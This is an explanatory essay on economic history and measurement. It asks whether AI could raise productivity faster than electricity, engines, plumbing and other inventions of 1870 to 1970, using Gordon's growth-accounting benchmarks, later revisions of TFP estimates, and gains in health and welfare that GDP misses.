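# How to Measure Whether AI Could Bring Faster Change Than the Great Inventions of 1870 to 1970

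## The great inventions of 1870 to 1970 and the comparison with AI

Between 1870 and 1970, electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water, modern chemistry and medicine, and the telephone and related inventions spread from a few workshops and rich households to almost everyone in the United States, changing how people lived and worked. The economist Robert Gordon of Northwestern University calls this period the "special century". Economists compare later technologies with it, most recently artificial intelligence, because output per hour of work grew faster between 1920 and 1970 than before or since. Some forecasters expect AI to change the economy as fast as the great inventions did, or faster, while others expect a modest gain. They disagree partly because they mean different things by "faster".

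### Daily life in 1870 and after

An American house in 1870 had no electricity and usually no piped water. Candles and oil lamps gave dim light and made the rooms smoky. Only the space around the hearth or stove was warm, and people took heated bricks to bed. Someone, generally the housewife, carried in the water for washing and cooking and carried out the waste. According to a North Carolina farmers' organisation cited in Gordon (2012), *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, the average housewife in the state walked 148 miles a year in 1885 while carrying 35 tons of water. In 1882 only two per cent of New York City's houses had a water connection, and each working horse dropped 20 to 50 pounds of manure a day. More than half of men worked on farms. In 1890 the railways killed one in 300 of their employees. Life expectancy at birth was 45.

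Most of the change in city homes came within two generations. Gordon (2016), in *The end of economic growth*, reports that no American household had electric wiring in 1880, and that by 1940 nearly all urban homes had it. By then 94 per cent of urban homes also had water and sewer pipes, and more than half had central heating and a refrigerator. These changes reached farms and small towns later. The number of registered motor vehicles in the country rose from 8,000 in 1900 to 26.8 million in 1930. By 1970 about three-quarters of Americans lived in towns, up from a quarter in 1870. Most workers had a two-day weekend and could expect a retirement, both of which had barely existed in 1870, and life expectancy had reached 72.

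### Gordon's thesis

Gordon's account of the century starts from the claim that the important inventions arrived close together. *Does the ‘New Economy’ Measure Up to the Great Inventions* (Gordon, 2000) groups them into five clusters, most of which had their main breakthrough between 1860 and 1900.

| Cluster | Early breakthroughs | What grew out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Light bulb (1879), first power station (1882) | Factory motors, washing machines, refrigeration, air conditioning |
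| Internal combustion engine | Four-stroke engine (1877), Karl Benz's three-wheeled car (1885) | Cars, lorries, aircraft, highways, suburbs, supermarkets |
| Petroleum and chemistry | Gradual, from the mid-nineteenth century | Fuels, plastics, medicines |
| Communication and entertainment | Telegraph (1844), telephone (1876), phonograph (1877), radio (1899) | Cinema, broadcasting, television |
| Running water and sanitation | Germ theory of disease (1864), spread of piped water after 1880 | Indoor bathrooms, sewers, fewer deaths from infection |

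*U.S. Economic Growth since 1870* (Gordon, 1999) has an earlier version of the list, with only four clusters. Gordon put plumbing in a footnote, as something to add if the subject were people's welfare and not productivity. So his original list of things that raised output per hour left out clean water, which may be the most valuable item in the table.

Gordon argues that the great inventions came when they did because inventors responded to technical opportunities that had just opened up. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Jacob Moscona and James Robinson objected that he gave too little weight to government and institutions. In *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, Gordon (2016) replied that the patent system and similar institutions stayed fairly stable throughout the period, so they could not explain a sudden rush of inventions.

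He then argues that many of the gains could happen only once. Travel went from the speed of a horse to that of a jet in little more than a century, and airliners today fly no faster than the Boeing 707 did in 1958. Indoor temperature went from freezing in winter and stifling in summer to a steady 22 degrees Celsius all year, and people don't want to change it further. A mostly rural country became a mostly urban one. Once people had made these changes and the smaller improvements that followed, the resulting growth died away.

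This part of Gordon's thesis is strong, but it shows only that one particular set of gains has run out. It leaves open whether another set of the same size remains. Gordon is careful not to predict that innovation will stop, and he lists confident pessimistic predictions that turned out wrong, including the Western Union memo of 1876 that dismissed the telephone.

Progress narrowed after 1970. Entertainment, communication and information processing advanced quickly, while food, clothing, transport, housing and working conditions improved slowly. Gordon gives much weight to only one kitchen appliance since 1970, the microwave oven. In 2014 American businesses and households spent only about 7 per cent of GDP on electronic entertainment, communications and information technology, so even very fast progress there affected only a small part of the economy. Gordon adds that an ageing population,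 rising inequality and public debt will hold back living standards, but that argument is separate from the one about inventions.

### The basic terms

Labour productivity is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. If a bakery that made 200 loaves in ten hours of labour now makes 300 in the same time, its labour productivity has risen by half, from 20 loaves an hour to 30.

Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that more or better labour and capital do not explain. If a bakery buys a second oven and each baker makes more bread as a result, economists call that capital deepening and leave it out of TFP. If the bakers make more bread with the same staff and ovens by doing their work in a better order, TFP rises. Gordon treats TFP as the best available proxy for the effect of innovation. He estimates that labour productivity grew by about 2.8 per cent a year between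 1920 and 1970, more than a percentage point faster than in the decades before and after, and he attributes all of the difference to TFP.

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Electricity is the usual example, since its use spread from lamps to factory motors, refrigerators and computers. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI appears to have all of these characteristics, though they find its effect on overall productivity small so far. A technology can meet the definition and still have a modest effect, as computers arguably did.

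Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the economy and society would match or exceed that of the industrial revolution. A system that could do most of the paid work people now do would qualify, but a very good translation program would not. Mainstream economists now use the term, as in *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2026), a volume from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

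### The same question about computers and the internet

People made a similar comparison in the late 1990s, when American productivity was growing quickly after a quarter-century of weakness and business magazines announced a "new economy" of computers and the internet. *Fortune* wrote in 1998 that the chip had changed people at least as pervasively as the electric motor had. In a 2000 paper, Gordon set what he called a tough test for that claim, requiring computers and the internet to equal the combined effect of all five clusters of great inventions. He concluded that they did not.

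Some of Gordon's reasons were statistical. After he removed the temporary boost that productivity gets in a boom, almost all the lasting improvement was in making computers and other durable goods, which was 12 per cent of the economy. In the other 88 per cent, where most of the computers were, the trend in TFP had slowed. His other reasons concerned how people used computers. A person has a fixed number of hours and a fixed typing speed, and Gordon noted that he wrote no faster than he had on his first computer in 1983, which had a hundredth of the memory. Much internet use replaced something that already existed, such as the printed airline timetable or the mail-order catalogue. Much of the spending was also defensive. Established booksellers, for example, built websites because Amazon had one, which shifted sales between firms without adding much to the total.

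Gordon also offered a thought experiment in which people in Houston choose between air conditioning and the internet, and people in Minneapolis choose between the internet and indoor plumbing. He later tried a version on live audiences, asking them to give up either running water and indoor toilets or every electronic device invented since 2002. They laughed because the answer was so obvious. The exercise is good at showing which invention people would least like to lose, but it is a poor guide to the pace of change because it compares a mature invention and all its offshoots with one that is a few years old.

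The next few years supported Gordon's main point better than his timing. He wrote in 2000 that the greatest benefits of computers probably lay a decade or more in the past, but productivity kept growing quickly until about 2004, when the boom ended. *The Slowdown in Productivity Growth and Policies That Can Restore It* (Moss, Nunn and Shambaugh, 2020) also describes the episode as a brief burst in half a century of generally slower growth. In 2012, Gordon counted eight years of fast growth from computers and the internet, compared with 81 years from the great inventions.

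Part of Gordon's argument carries over to AI, but several of his reasons depended on computers needing people. He wrote that lorries would always need at least one driver, and that word processors and spreadsheets needed human hands on a keyboard. Those reasons are now weaker. Driverless taxis carry passengers, and McAfee (2026), in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, reports that the head of Anthropic confirmed to him that AI had written essentially all of Claude Cowork, one of the company's products. When software does the typing, a person's typing speed is no longer the limit. But people still have limited time to enjoy what AI makes, and firms can spend on AI defensively, as they did on websites.

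Gordon has not changed his view. He told Marketplace in *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) that AI is "not going to be a revolution", because he doubts that it can automate a large enough share of tasks to shift the whole economy. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson disagrees, and has bet him $400 that American labour productivity outside farming will grow by more than 1.8 per cent a year on average from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029.

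### Three meanings of "faster change"

Predictions differ widely on whether AI could bring faster change than the great inventions did. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, collect predictions by people in the AI industry that range from GDP growth of 10 to 15 per cent a year to an economy that doubles annually. They think 4 to 5 per cent is a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and that even this would be massive. In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) doubts that AI will match even the short computer boom, and expects it to create a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided.

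These are all claims about the growth rate, meaning how much output, or output per hour, rises in a year. The bet between Gordon and Brynjolfsson is also about the growth rate, but its threshold is a percentage point below the pace of 1920 to 1970, so Brynjolfsson could win comfortably even if AI fell well short of the great inventions.

The total gain in productivity depends on how long growth lasts as well as how fast it is. Growth of 3 per cent a year for eight years raises output per hour by about 27 per cent, while growth of 2 per cent a year for eighty years raises it almost fivefold. During the computer boom of 1996 to 2004, productivity grew slightly faster than its average from 1891 to 1972. Computers and the internet therefore matched the great inventions on growth rate, but their total gain was far smaller because the boom was short. Gordon estimated in 2012 that it had made up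 only about 13 per cent of the productivity shortfall that had built up since growth slowed in 1972.

"Faster change" can also mean a deeper change in how people live, which can happen while growth looks ordinary. Britain's industrial revolution is the best example. *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think* (Rinehart, 2026) reports that Britain's economy grew by 2.3 per cent a year in the strongest period, about as fast as the US economy grew between 2000 and 2025. Few people would say that American life changed as much in those 25 years as British life did in the age of Dickens. The British figure was remarkable because output per person there had grown by roughly 0.2 per cent a year for the four centuries before 1700.

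A technology can also remain essential long after it has stopped adding to growth. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle writes that electricity generation is now only about 2 per cent of British GDP and printing 0.5 per cent. Modern life would be impossible without either, but neither still drives growth. She expects the same of AI if it succeeds, because its share of the economy will shrink as its output gets cheap.

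A claim about AI can be true in one of these senses and false in another. Suppose Moll and Imas are right and growth runs at 4 to 5 per cent for a decade. If most of that growth came from higher output per hour, AI would bring faster productivity growth than the 1920 to 1970 average. If the boom then faded as the last one did, the total gain would be less than a fifth of the gain over those fifty years, and it would still be unclear whether daily life had changed as much as it did when homes got running water.

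## How fast productivity grew in the great inventions century

The usual benchmark for AI is the growth in American output per hour between 1920 and 1970, which Gordon puts at 2.82 per cent a year. Invention produced only part of that growth. Workers also had more schooling and more machines and buildings to work with. The figure also depends on which fifty years Gordon picked.

### Growth accounting

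Economists separate these sources of growth with a method they call growth accounting, which Robert Solow made famous in 1957. It divides the growth of output per hour into three parts:

*growth in output per hour = contribution of education + contribution of capital deepening + TFP growth*

The contribution of capital deepening is the growth of capital per hour times capital's share of national income, about 0.3. The contribution of education is the growth in labour quality, which economists infer from schooling and the higher wages that go with it, times labour's share, about 0.7. These weights assume that firms pay for each worker and machine roughly what it adds to output.

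Suppose output per hour grows by 2.8 per cent a year, capital per hour by 2 per cent and labour quality by 0.5 per cent. Capital deepening then accounts for 0.6 percentage points (0.3 × 2) and education for 0.35 (0.7 × 0.5). Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the remaining 1.85 points. Nobody observes TFP directly, so any mistake in counting hours, valuing machines or adjusting for prices ends up in it.

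The table below applies the formula to Gordon's three periods. *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) reports the TFP rates from Gordon's book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*. The column for education and capital is calculated by subtraction.

| Period | Output per hour (% a year) | Education and capital deepening (points) | TFP (points) | TFP's share of growth |
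|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1890–1920 | 1.50 | 1.04 | 0.46 | 31% |
| 1920–1970 | 2.82 | 0.93 | 1.89 | 67% |
| 1970–2014 | 1.62 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 40% |

Schooling and extra capital together added about one percentage point a year to productivity growth in every period, so Gordon credits the faster growth from 1920 to 1970 to total factor productivity (TFP). He describes TFP growth in those years as almost triple that of the other two periods. That is right for the years after 1970, but it understates the difference from the years before 1920, when TFP grew only a quarter as fast.

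Compounded over fifty years, annual growth of 2.82 per cent multiplies output per hour by about 4.0, while growth of 1.62 per cent multiplies it by about 2.2. If productivity had grown at its post-1970 rate from 1920 to 1970, an hour's work in 1970 would have produced 44 per cent less than it did.

### Fifty fast years, not a hundred

Productivity grew fast only in the second half of Gordon's special century, from about 1920. His accounts start in 1890, and for the next thirty years output per hour grew more slowly than in the disappointing decades after 1970, even though the light bulb, the telephone and Benz's car all existed by 1890. Gordon (2018) recalls in *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation* that the economist Solomon Fabricant had already remarked on the change of pace in 1961.

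A forecaster could argue that AI is young and that the right comparison is with 1890 to 1920, when electricity was young. The benchmark would then be productivity growth of 1.50 per cent a year. That is lower than the American average for 1970 to 2014, so exceeding it would show very little.

Averaging over the whole wave gives an intermediate benchmark. *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth* (Gordon, 2014) puts growth in output per hour at 2.36 per cent a year for 1891 to 1972 and 1.59 per cent after that, a drop of about 0.8 points. Starting the average in 1920 makes the drop 1.2 points. Growth during the computer boom of 1996 to 2004, at 2.54 per cent, was faster than the average from 1891 but slower than the average from 1920. The boom therefore matched the growth rate of the great inventions only if the average includes the slow decades before 1920.

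Small changes in dates matter for short periods as well. Gordon's 2016 figure for the computer boom is 2.26 per cent, because he started it in 1994 instead of 1996 and used later data. Productivity also moves with the business cycle, so growth measured from a slump to a boom will look too fast. Gordon's 2018 paper therefore measures growth between years with similar unemployment: 5.2 per cent in 1920, 5.0 in 1970, 4.6 in 2006 and 4.7 at the end of 2016. Measured this way, output per hour grew by 1.75 per cent a year from 1970 to 2006 and by 0.97 per cent from 2006 to 2016.

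### When the wave peaked

Economists who have studied these figures mostly agree that TFP grew fastest in the middle of the twentieth century, but they disagree about the decade. The date affects how the peak is explained, and therefore what AI has to match. If growth peaked during the Second World War, the benchmark includes a burst of government-financed production that has little to do with the spread of a new technology in peacetime.

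Gordon has changed his view of when productivity grew fastest. *Revisiting U.S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century* (Gordon 2010) found by far the fastest TFP growth in 1928 to 1950. This result is due in large part to a 1999 revision of the national accounts, which changed how statisticians adjusted output for prices. The revision widened the gap between annual TFP growth in 1928 to 1950 and in 1913 to 1928 from about half a percentage point to 1.85 points.

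By 2016 Gordon had placed the peak in the 1940s, with TFP growth of 3.4 per cent a year against 1.8 per cent in the 1930s, and he attributed much of it to the war. He argued that factories under pressure to fill military orders learned better methods and retained them afterwards. The government also paid for new plants, and the number of machine tools in American industry doubled between 1940 and 1945.

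Alexander Field (2017), in *The Impact of World War II on the Growth of U.S. Potential*, objects first to the dates, because the economy was still recovering from the Depression in 1940. TFP rises in a recovery because idle staff and machines go back to work. Field prefers to measure between peaks of the business cycle, from 1929 to 1941 and from 1941 to 1948. Manufacturing TFP fell over the second period.

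The gains of those years came mainly from shops and wholesalers, railways, and electric and gas utilities, all of which had been short of capital during the war. Field also doubts that wartime lessons carried over to peacetime production. American carmakers built no civilian cars between February 1942 and October 1945, and he thinks experience making bombers and tanks did little to improve how cars and refrigerators were made afterward.

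Crafts (2016), in a review with the same title as Gordon's book, *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, agreed that TFP growth peaked in the second and third quarters of the century but was not persuaded by the argument for a wartime leap. He pointed out that private research spending and highway investment had fallen during the war. Gordon stood by the argument, adding that the new machine tools had a more modern design than the old ones.

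Field's argument is stronger. Extra machine tools are extra capital, so growth accounting should attribute most of their effect to capital deepening. Manufacturing received most of the tools, and its total factor productivity fell.

Field placed the peak in 1929 to 1941, which he called the most technologically progressive decade of the century. He relied on figures John Kendrick published in 1961, which showed TFP growing by 2.31 per cent a year in private business outside farming. Bakker and colleagues rebuilt those figures and added finance, construction, trade and two smaller industries, which raised the share of the private economy they could measure directly from 54 to 78 per cent. They also used census records of age, sex and schooling to estimate the quality of labour in each industry.

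The adjustment for labour quality made the most difference. Kendrick had allowed for workers moving into better-paid occupations, but not for rising education within each occupation. This was a large omission, because high-school enrolment among 14- to 17-year-olds rose from 11 per cent in 1900 to 68 per cent in 1938. With schooling included, estimated labour quality growth between 1899 and 1941 rises from 0.3 to 0.8 per cent a year, and estimated TFP growth falls from 1.7 to 1.3 per cent.

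Bakker and colleagues could join the two series because the new method resembles the one the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses for the years after 1948. The combined series covers only the private economy and leaves out 1941 to 1948.

| Period | TFP growth (% a year) | Total rise in TFP over the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1899–1909 | 0.93 | 10% |
| 1909–1919 | 0.64 | 7% |
| 1919–1929 | 1.63 | 18% |
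| 1929–1941 | 1.86 | 25% |
| 1948–1960 | 1.98 | 27% |
| 1960–1973 | 2.21 | 33% |
| 1973–1989 | 0.48 | 8% |
| 1989–2000 | 0.97 | 11% |
| 2000–2007 | 1.44 | 11% |

On these figures, TFP growth rose in steps from the First World War to the early 1970s and then fell sharply. Growth in the 1930s was remarkably strong for a depression, but it was stronger in the 1960s.

Field also argued that 1941 was a poor year to stop, since 9.9 per cent of the workforce was still unemployed. He estimated what TFP would have been at full employment, and this utilisation adjustment added nearly half a percentage point a year to growth since 1929. Bakker and colleagues reject the adjustment because unemployment in 1941 was only about 6 per cent if people on government relief work count as employed, and factory pay rose by 10.6 per cent that year, which suggests the economy had little spare capacity. By their estimates,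 only an adjustment as large as Field's would put TFP growth in 1929 to 1941 back ahead of growth in 1960 to 1973.

None of this changes the fifty-year average much. Over the years between 1919 and 1973 that Bakker and colleagues cover, TFP grew by about 1.9 per cent a year, almost exactly Gordon's figure for 1920 to 1970. So the average is a much safer benchmark than any single decade.

The choice of method matters, however. Kendrick's approach attributes about 80 per cent of the growth in output per hour between 1929 and 1969 to TFP, and the newer one attributes about 65 per cent. The share left for TFP shrinks as economists count education and capital more fully. Bureau of Labor Statistics TFP figures for the AI years are better compared with the newer estimates, since they would look too weak next to Kendrick's.

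### How much the great inventions contributed

Gordon attributes the wave to the great inventions, but he did not calculate how much each one contributed. Bakker and colleagues tried to do so by multiplying TFP growth in each of the industries closest to the inventions by that industry's share of output, then adding up the results. These industries included electrical machinery and power supply, oil, chemicals and rubber, vehicles and local transport, telephones, and entertainment. They also included shops and wholesalers, because Gordon treats supermarkets as an offshoot of the car.

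These industries supplied 38 per cent of TFP growth between 1899 and 1941, or 0.49 percentage points a year. Their contribution rose from 0.27 points a year in the first decade of the century to 0.84 points between 1929 and 1941. Shops and wholesalers provided nearly half of the total. Much of the economy's remaining TFP growth came from industries such as railways, farming and food processing.

The 38 per cent figure probably understates the inventions' contribution. Farms used engines, pesticides and artificial fertiliser, for example, but the method counts the resulting gains as farming's. Bakker and colleagues tested for such spillovers by checking whether industries that added more of the new equipment also had a larger increase in TFP growth. They found some in manufacturing, which raised the great inventions' share to 56 per cent in the 1930s. But that estimate rests on only 19 industries,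 and the effect disappeared when they added the rest of the economy. They think the wider growth owed more to American competition, schooling and research.

Between 1974 and 2012, the industries that produce information technology added 0.43 percentage points a year to TFP growth in private business outside farming, almost as much as the great-invention industries had added before 1941. If shops and wholesalers are left out, the great-invention industries' contribution drops to about 0.27 points, less than that of information technology. Productivity still grew faster overall in the earlier period because many other industries were improving at the same time.

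Even if the firms that build AI contribute as much as the electrical and motor industries did, total productivity growth could therefore stay far below its 1920 to 1970 pace. Matching that pace would also require TFP to grow quickly in the industries that only use AI.

### Constant amounts or constant percentages

All of these comparisons use percentage rates, which Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, thinks are the wrong way to describe TFP growth. In *Additive Growth* (2022), he argues that TFP grows by a roughly constant amount each year rather than by a constant percentage.

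American TFP has risen by about 0.0245 a year since 1947, on a scale where its 1947 level is 1. Because the yearly gain has stayed about the same while TFP has risen, the percentage growth rate has fallen, from 2.45 per cent in the first year to about 1.2 per cent after forty years, when TFP had doubled, and about 1 per cent after sixty.

Philippon compared two forecasts of TFP that could have been made in 1983 using data from 1947 onwards, one assuming constant percentage growth and the other constant yearly gains. The constant-gains forecast would have been far more accurate up to 2019, while the percentage forecast would have been too high, leaving the forecaster to puzzle over an apparent slowdown. From 1890 to 2019, the percentage model's errors ten and twenty years ahead were roughly 25 to 40 per cent larger than the constant-gains model's, or worse, depending on how quickly the forecaster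 updated the trend.

A newer test gives the same result. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, let the trend in each model drift over time and scored its ten-year forecasts, using data from 1890 to 2022 without the war years. The data up to about 1960 were not enough to tell the models apart. By 2022 the probability of the additive model was close to one, even for someone who had initially strongly favoured the percentage-growth model. The finding also held for most of the 23 countries they examined.

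The American series has one clear break, around 1930, which Philippon links to the large-scale use of electricity. With TFP set at 1 in 1890, the yearly gain was about 0.02 before the break and about 0.07 by 1950, and it has stayed near that level since. On this account, the great inventions more than tripled the yearly gain, and the slowdown after 1970, which Gordon explains by the exhaustion of those inventions, largely disappears.

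Output per hour still curves upwards in Philippon's model, because higher TFP makes it worth investing in more capital. Around 2010, output per hour was rising by about 87 cents a year.

If TFP has kept rising by 0.0245 a year, it is now just over 2.9 times its 1947 level, and another year at that pace adds only about 0.8 per cent. Growth at Gordon's 1.89 per cent would need yearly gains more than twice as large as any sustained since the war. If AI brought back that rate, a forecaster who assumes constant yearly gains should therefore count it as a new break, of the same kind as the one in 1930, while a forecaster who assumes constant percentage growth would see only a recovery.

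Jones and colleagues claim only that a straight line is a useful approximation, and they cannot rule out a gentle upward curve. Unlike Gordon's TFP, their main data are not adjusted for schooling, and a series that is adjusted shows some slowing even when growth is measured in absolute amounts. The model also does not predict breaks in the trend. It missed the one in the 1930s, so its good record since then is weak evidence about whether AI will cause another.

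### From output per hour to the median income

What people can buy depends on how much they work and how the income is divided, as well as on output per hour. Over 1920 to 2014, Gordon follows American growth through four steps:

- output per hour grew by 2.26 per cent a year;
- output per person grew by 2.11 per cent, because people worked fewer hours on average;
- the median income per person, that of someone in the middle of the distribution, grew by 1.82 per cent, because incomes at the top rose faster;
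- the median income after taxes and government benefits grew by 1.69 per cent.

The gaps look small, but over 94 years output per hour rose about eightfold and the median income about five and a half times.

Output per person equals output per hour times hours per person, so it can grow faster or slower than output per hour. From 1920 to 1970, hours per person fell by 0.36 per cent a year, so output per person grew by 2.46 per cent a year while output per hour grew by 2.82 per cent. Americans took part of the gain as free time, which GDP does not count.

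Between 1972 and 1996, women's move into paid work raised hours per person by 0.57 per cent a year. Output per person therefore grew by 1.95 per cent a year even though output per hour grew by only 1.38 per cent, which made the productivity slump easy to miss in household incomes. After 2006, hours per person fell by 0.62 per cent a year, and output per person grew by only 0.35 per cent.

AI could widen the gap between growth in output per hour and growth in output per person. If it replaced many workers who did not find other jobs, growth in output per hour might exceed the 1920 to 1970 rate while growth in output per person fell well short of it.

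The gap between average and median income growth is harder to measure. Gordon allows about 0.4 percentage points a year for rising inequality since 1975, but the sources he compares for 1970 to 2014 disagree. The tax records he cites show average income growing 0.68 points a year faster than the income of the bottom 90 per cent. A later dataset, which counts individuals and includes taxes and benefits, shows a difference of only 0.33 points. A forecast of AI's effect that is sound for output per hour could therefore be far off for the typical household's income.

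### Thresholds for AI-era growth

Anyone who claims that AI will bring faster growth than the great inventions did should specify the measure and period they are comparing it with. The rates below are averages over decades, so a year or two of faster growth is not enough to beat them.

The GDP threshold depends on how fast total hours of work grow. Hours grew by 0.89 per cent a year between 1920 and 1970, mostly because the population grew. If they now grew by only 0.38 per cent a year, as they did from 2006 to 2016, output per hour could match its old pace with GDP growth of about 3.2 per cent.

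A shorter boom could also produce the same gain if growth were faster. Output per hour would have to grow by about 7.2 per cent a year to quadruple in twenty years instead of fifty.

| Measure | Growth to beat | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, recent norm | 1.62% a year | 1970–2014, Gordon |
| Output per hour, whole wave | 2.36% a year | 1891–1972, Gordon |
| Output per hour, fast half | 2.82% a year | 1920–1970, Gordon |
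| TFP, fast half | 1.89% a year | 1920–1970, Bakker and colleagues, from Gordon's book |
| TFP, fastest stretch | 2.21% a year | 1960–1973, Bakker and colleagues |
| TFP, constant yearly gain | 0.0245 a year (1947 = 1), now about 0.8% | since 1947, Philippon |
| Output per person | 2.46% a year | 1920–1970, Gordon |
| GDP | 3.71% a year, or about 3.2% with slow growth in hours | 1920–1970, Gordon |
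| Median income per person | 1.82% a year | 1920–2014, Gordon |
| Total gain in output per hour | Fourfold | 1920–1970, from Gordon's rate |

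## Counting the gains in health, housework and comfort that GDP missed

Every growth rate in those thresholds is calculated from GDP or its components, and GDP left out much of what the great inventions did for people. When a city cleaned its water in 1910, GDP counted the water bills but not the benefit of fewer children catching typhoid. An AI boom could therefore exceed the thresholds and still do less for people than the great inventions did.

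Gordon names two errors in GDP. It leaves out benefits that have no market price, such as a baby's better chance of surviving its first year, so economists have to estimate their value from other evidence. It also undercounts benefits that do have a price, because statisticians adjust for inflation with price indexes that overstate it. A better index would correct the second error.

Both errors affect the measurement of medicine. *The Health of Nations* (Nordhaus, 2002) explains that GDP includes health care spending, but statisticians measure the volume of care mainly by counting things like doctor visits and days in hospital. When a drug replaces an operation, measured output can therefore fall even if patients do better.

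### New goods and the price index

The US consumer price index (CPI) tracks the prices households pay for a sample of goods and services. In their introduction to *The Economics of New Goods*, Bresnahan and Gordon (1996) describe how new products entered the sample late, after their steepest price falls. Cars did not enter until 1935. Daniel Raff and Manuel Trajtenberg estimated that the price of a car of constant quality fell by roughly 5 per cent a year relative to other prices between 1906 and 1940, and faster in the first decade. The videocassette recorder entered in 1987, about ten years after it began selling in volume.

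Statisticians also missed gains when they replaced old items in a price index with new ones. They priced both in the same month and treated the whole price difference as a difference in quality. If a $1 lamp replaced an equally bright $2 lamp, they counted the new lamp as half as good, and the index showed no fall in price.

### The price of light

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, avoided the problem by pricing light instead of lamps and fuel. For each device, from a wood fire to a compact fluorescent bulb, he calculated how many lumens (units of visible light) it gave per unit of energy. Dividing the price of a unit of energy by that number gives the price of light. Dividing again by the hourly wage gives the working time needed to buy it.

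Human Progress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* gives his results for 1,000 lumen-hours. A 60-watt bulb produces 860 lumens, so the last column of the table converts his results into the work needed for as much light as that bulb gives in an hour.

| Date | Work for 1,000 lumen-hours | Work for one hour of a 60-watt bulb's light |
|---|---|---|
| Palaeolithic | 58 hours | 50 hours |
| 1800 | 5.4 hours | 4 hours 40 minutes |
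| 1900 | 0.22 hours | 11 minutes |
| 1992 | 0.00012 hours | Less than half a second |

The cost in working time fell about 25-fold in the nineteenth century and about 1,800-fold between 1900 and 1992.

The money price of light fell to one three-hundredth of its 1800 level by 1992. Nordhaus compared this with an index based on the price of energy, and found that the true price fell by 3.6 per cent a year relative to that index. Over 192 years the gap compounds to a factor of almost 900, so the index would have shown light becoming about three times as expensive. The error is nearly the same size as the 900-fold rise in lighting efficiency that the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) quotes from Nordhaus for the same years, because energy prices do not reflect how well a lamp turns energy into light.

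Light is an extreme case, and households spend only a small part of their income on it. Nordhaus therefore guessed how far official prices were wrong for other goods, from food, which had changed little, to transport and medicine, which had changed enormously. Official figures show real wages rising 13-fold between 1800 and 1992. They rose 40-fold under his cautious guess and 190-fold under his bold one, which would add about 0.6 or 1.4 percentage points a year to their growth.

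Charles Hulten, who commented on the paper, used these guesses to calculate what Americans lived on in 1800. Disposable income per person was about $17,200 in 1991, so a 190-fold rise implies the equivalent of $90 a year in 1800. Nobody could live on that, so the 190-fold guess must be wrong. The 40-fold guess implies only $430 a year, which is hard to believe.

Making lamps 900 times better improves people's lives by much less than that, partly because extra light becomes less valuable the more of it they have. The first lamp in a dark house lets a family read in the evening, while the twentieth lights an empty corridor.

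A thought experiment by Bresnahan and Gordon gives a more modest figure. People choose whether to spend $1,000 from the 1893 Sears, Roebuck mail-order catalogue at 1893 prices or from the 1993 catalogue at 1993 prices. Official indexes imply that people needed more than ten times as much money in 1993 to live as well as in 1893. Bresnahan and Gordon think most people would say three, five or seven times, which would mean that the indexes overstated inflation by roughly 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points a year. This range rests on their guess at other people's rough estimates, but it suggests an error large enough to matter and far smaller than the one for light.

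### Turning longer lives into a growth rate

As life expectancy rose from 45 to 72 years, infant deaths became far rarer. Gordon puts infant mortality at 22 per cent in 1890 and less than 1 per cent after 1950. The survival rates Nordhaus used imply that infant mortality was 13 per cent in 1900 and still 4 per cent in 1950, so the fall below 1 per cent must have come well after 1950.

To express gains like these as economic growth, economists need to know how much income people would give up for a lower risk of death. They estimate this mainly from wages in dangerous jobs. If workers want an extra $30 a year to accept an additional one-in-100,000 chance of dying, then 100,000 of them together receive $3 million for one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. It reflects how people value small risks, so it does not mean that anyone would agree to die for $3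 million.

Nordhaus chose $3 million at 1990 prices and scaled it to average consumption in other years. His worked example covers 1975 to 1995:

1. The average death rate fell by 2,249 per million people a year.
2. He multiplied that by $2.66 million, the value of a statistical life adjusted to the period, and got a gain of $5,980 per person.
3. Average consumption was $14,700 per person, so the gain came to about 40 per cent of consumption, or 2 per cent a year over the two decades.

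He also did the calculation with years of life. Life expectancy, averaged across the people then alive, rose by 2.1 years. He estimated that each extra year was worth the same as $2,600 more consumption annually, so the gain was about $5,400, or 1.6 per cent a year. The figures in the table below use actual survival rates and several versions of each method.

| Period | Growth in consumption per person (% a year) | Health gain, by years of life (% of consumption a year) | Health gain, by death rates (% of consumption a year) |
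|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1925 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.9–3.2 |
| 1925–1950 | 1.8 | 3.2–3.3 | 4.0–4.2 |
| 1950–1975 | 2.4 | 1.8–1.9 | 2.3–2.6 |
| 1975–1995 | 2.0 | 1.6–1.7 | 1.8–2.0 |

Over the whole period, longer life was worth about as much as the growth of everything else Americans consumed. To test whether that was plausible, Nordhaus asked people to choose between 1948 health with 1998 living standards in everything else, and 1998 health with 1948 living standards in everything else. Most chose 1998 health or found the choice very hard, and older people almost always chose 1998 health.

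Crafts applied the death-rate method to Gordon's century with a newer value of a statistical life, 178.8 times GDP per person, or $9.2 million in 2012. At that value, a fall of one death per thousand people a year is worth about 18 per cent of a year's income. According to Gordon's summary, the adjustment triples the growth of GDP per person in both 1900–1929 and 1929–1950. Nordhaus's figures roughly agree, since adding his health gains multiplies consumption growth by 2.2 to 2.6 in 1900–1925 and by 2.8 to 3.3 in 1925–1950.

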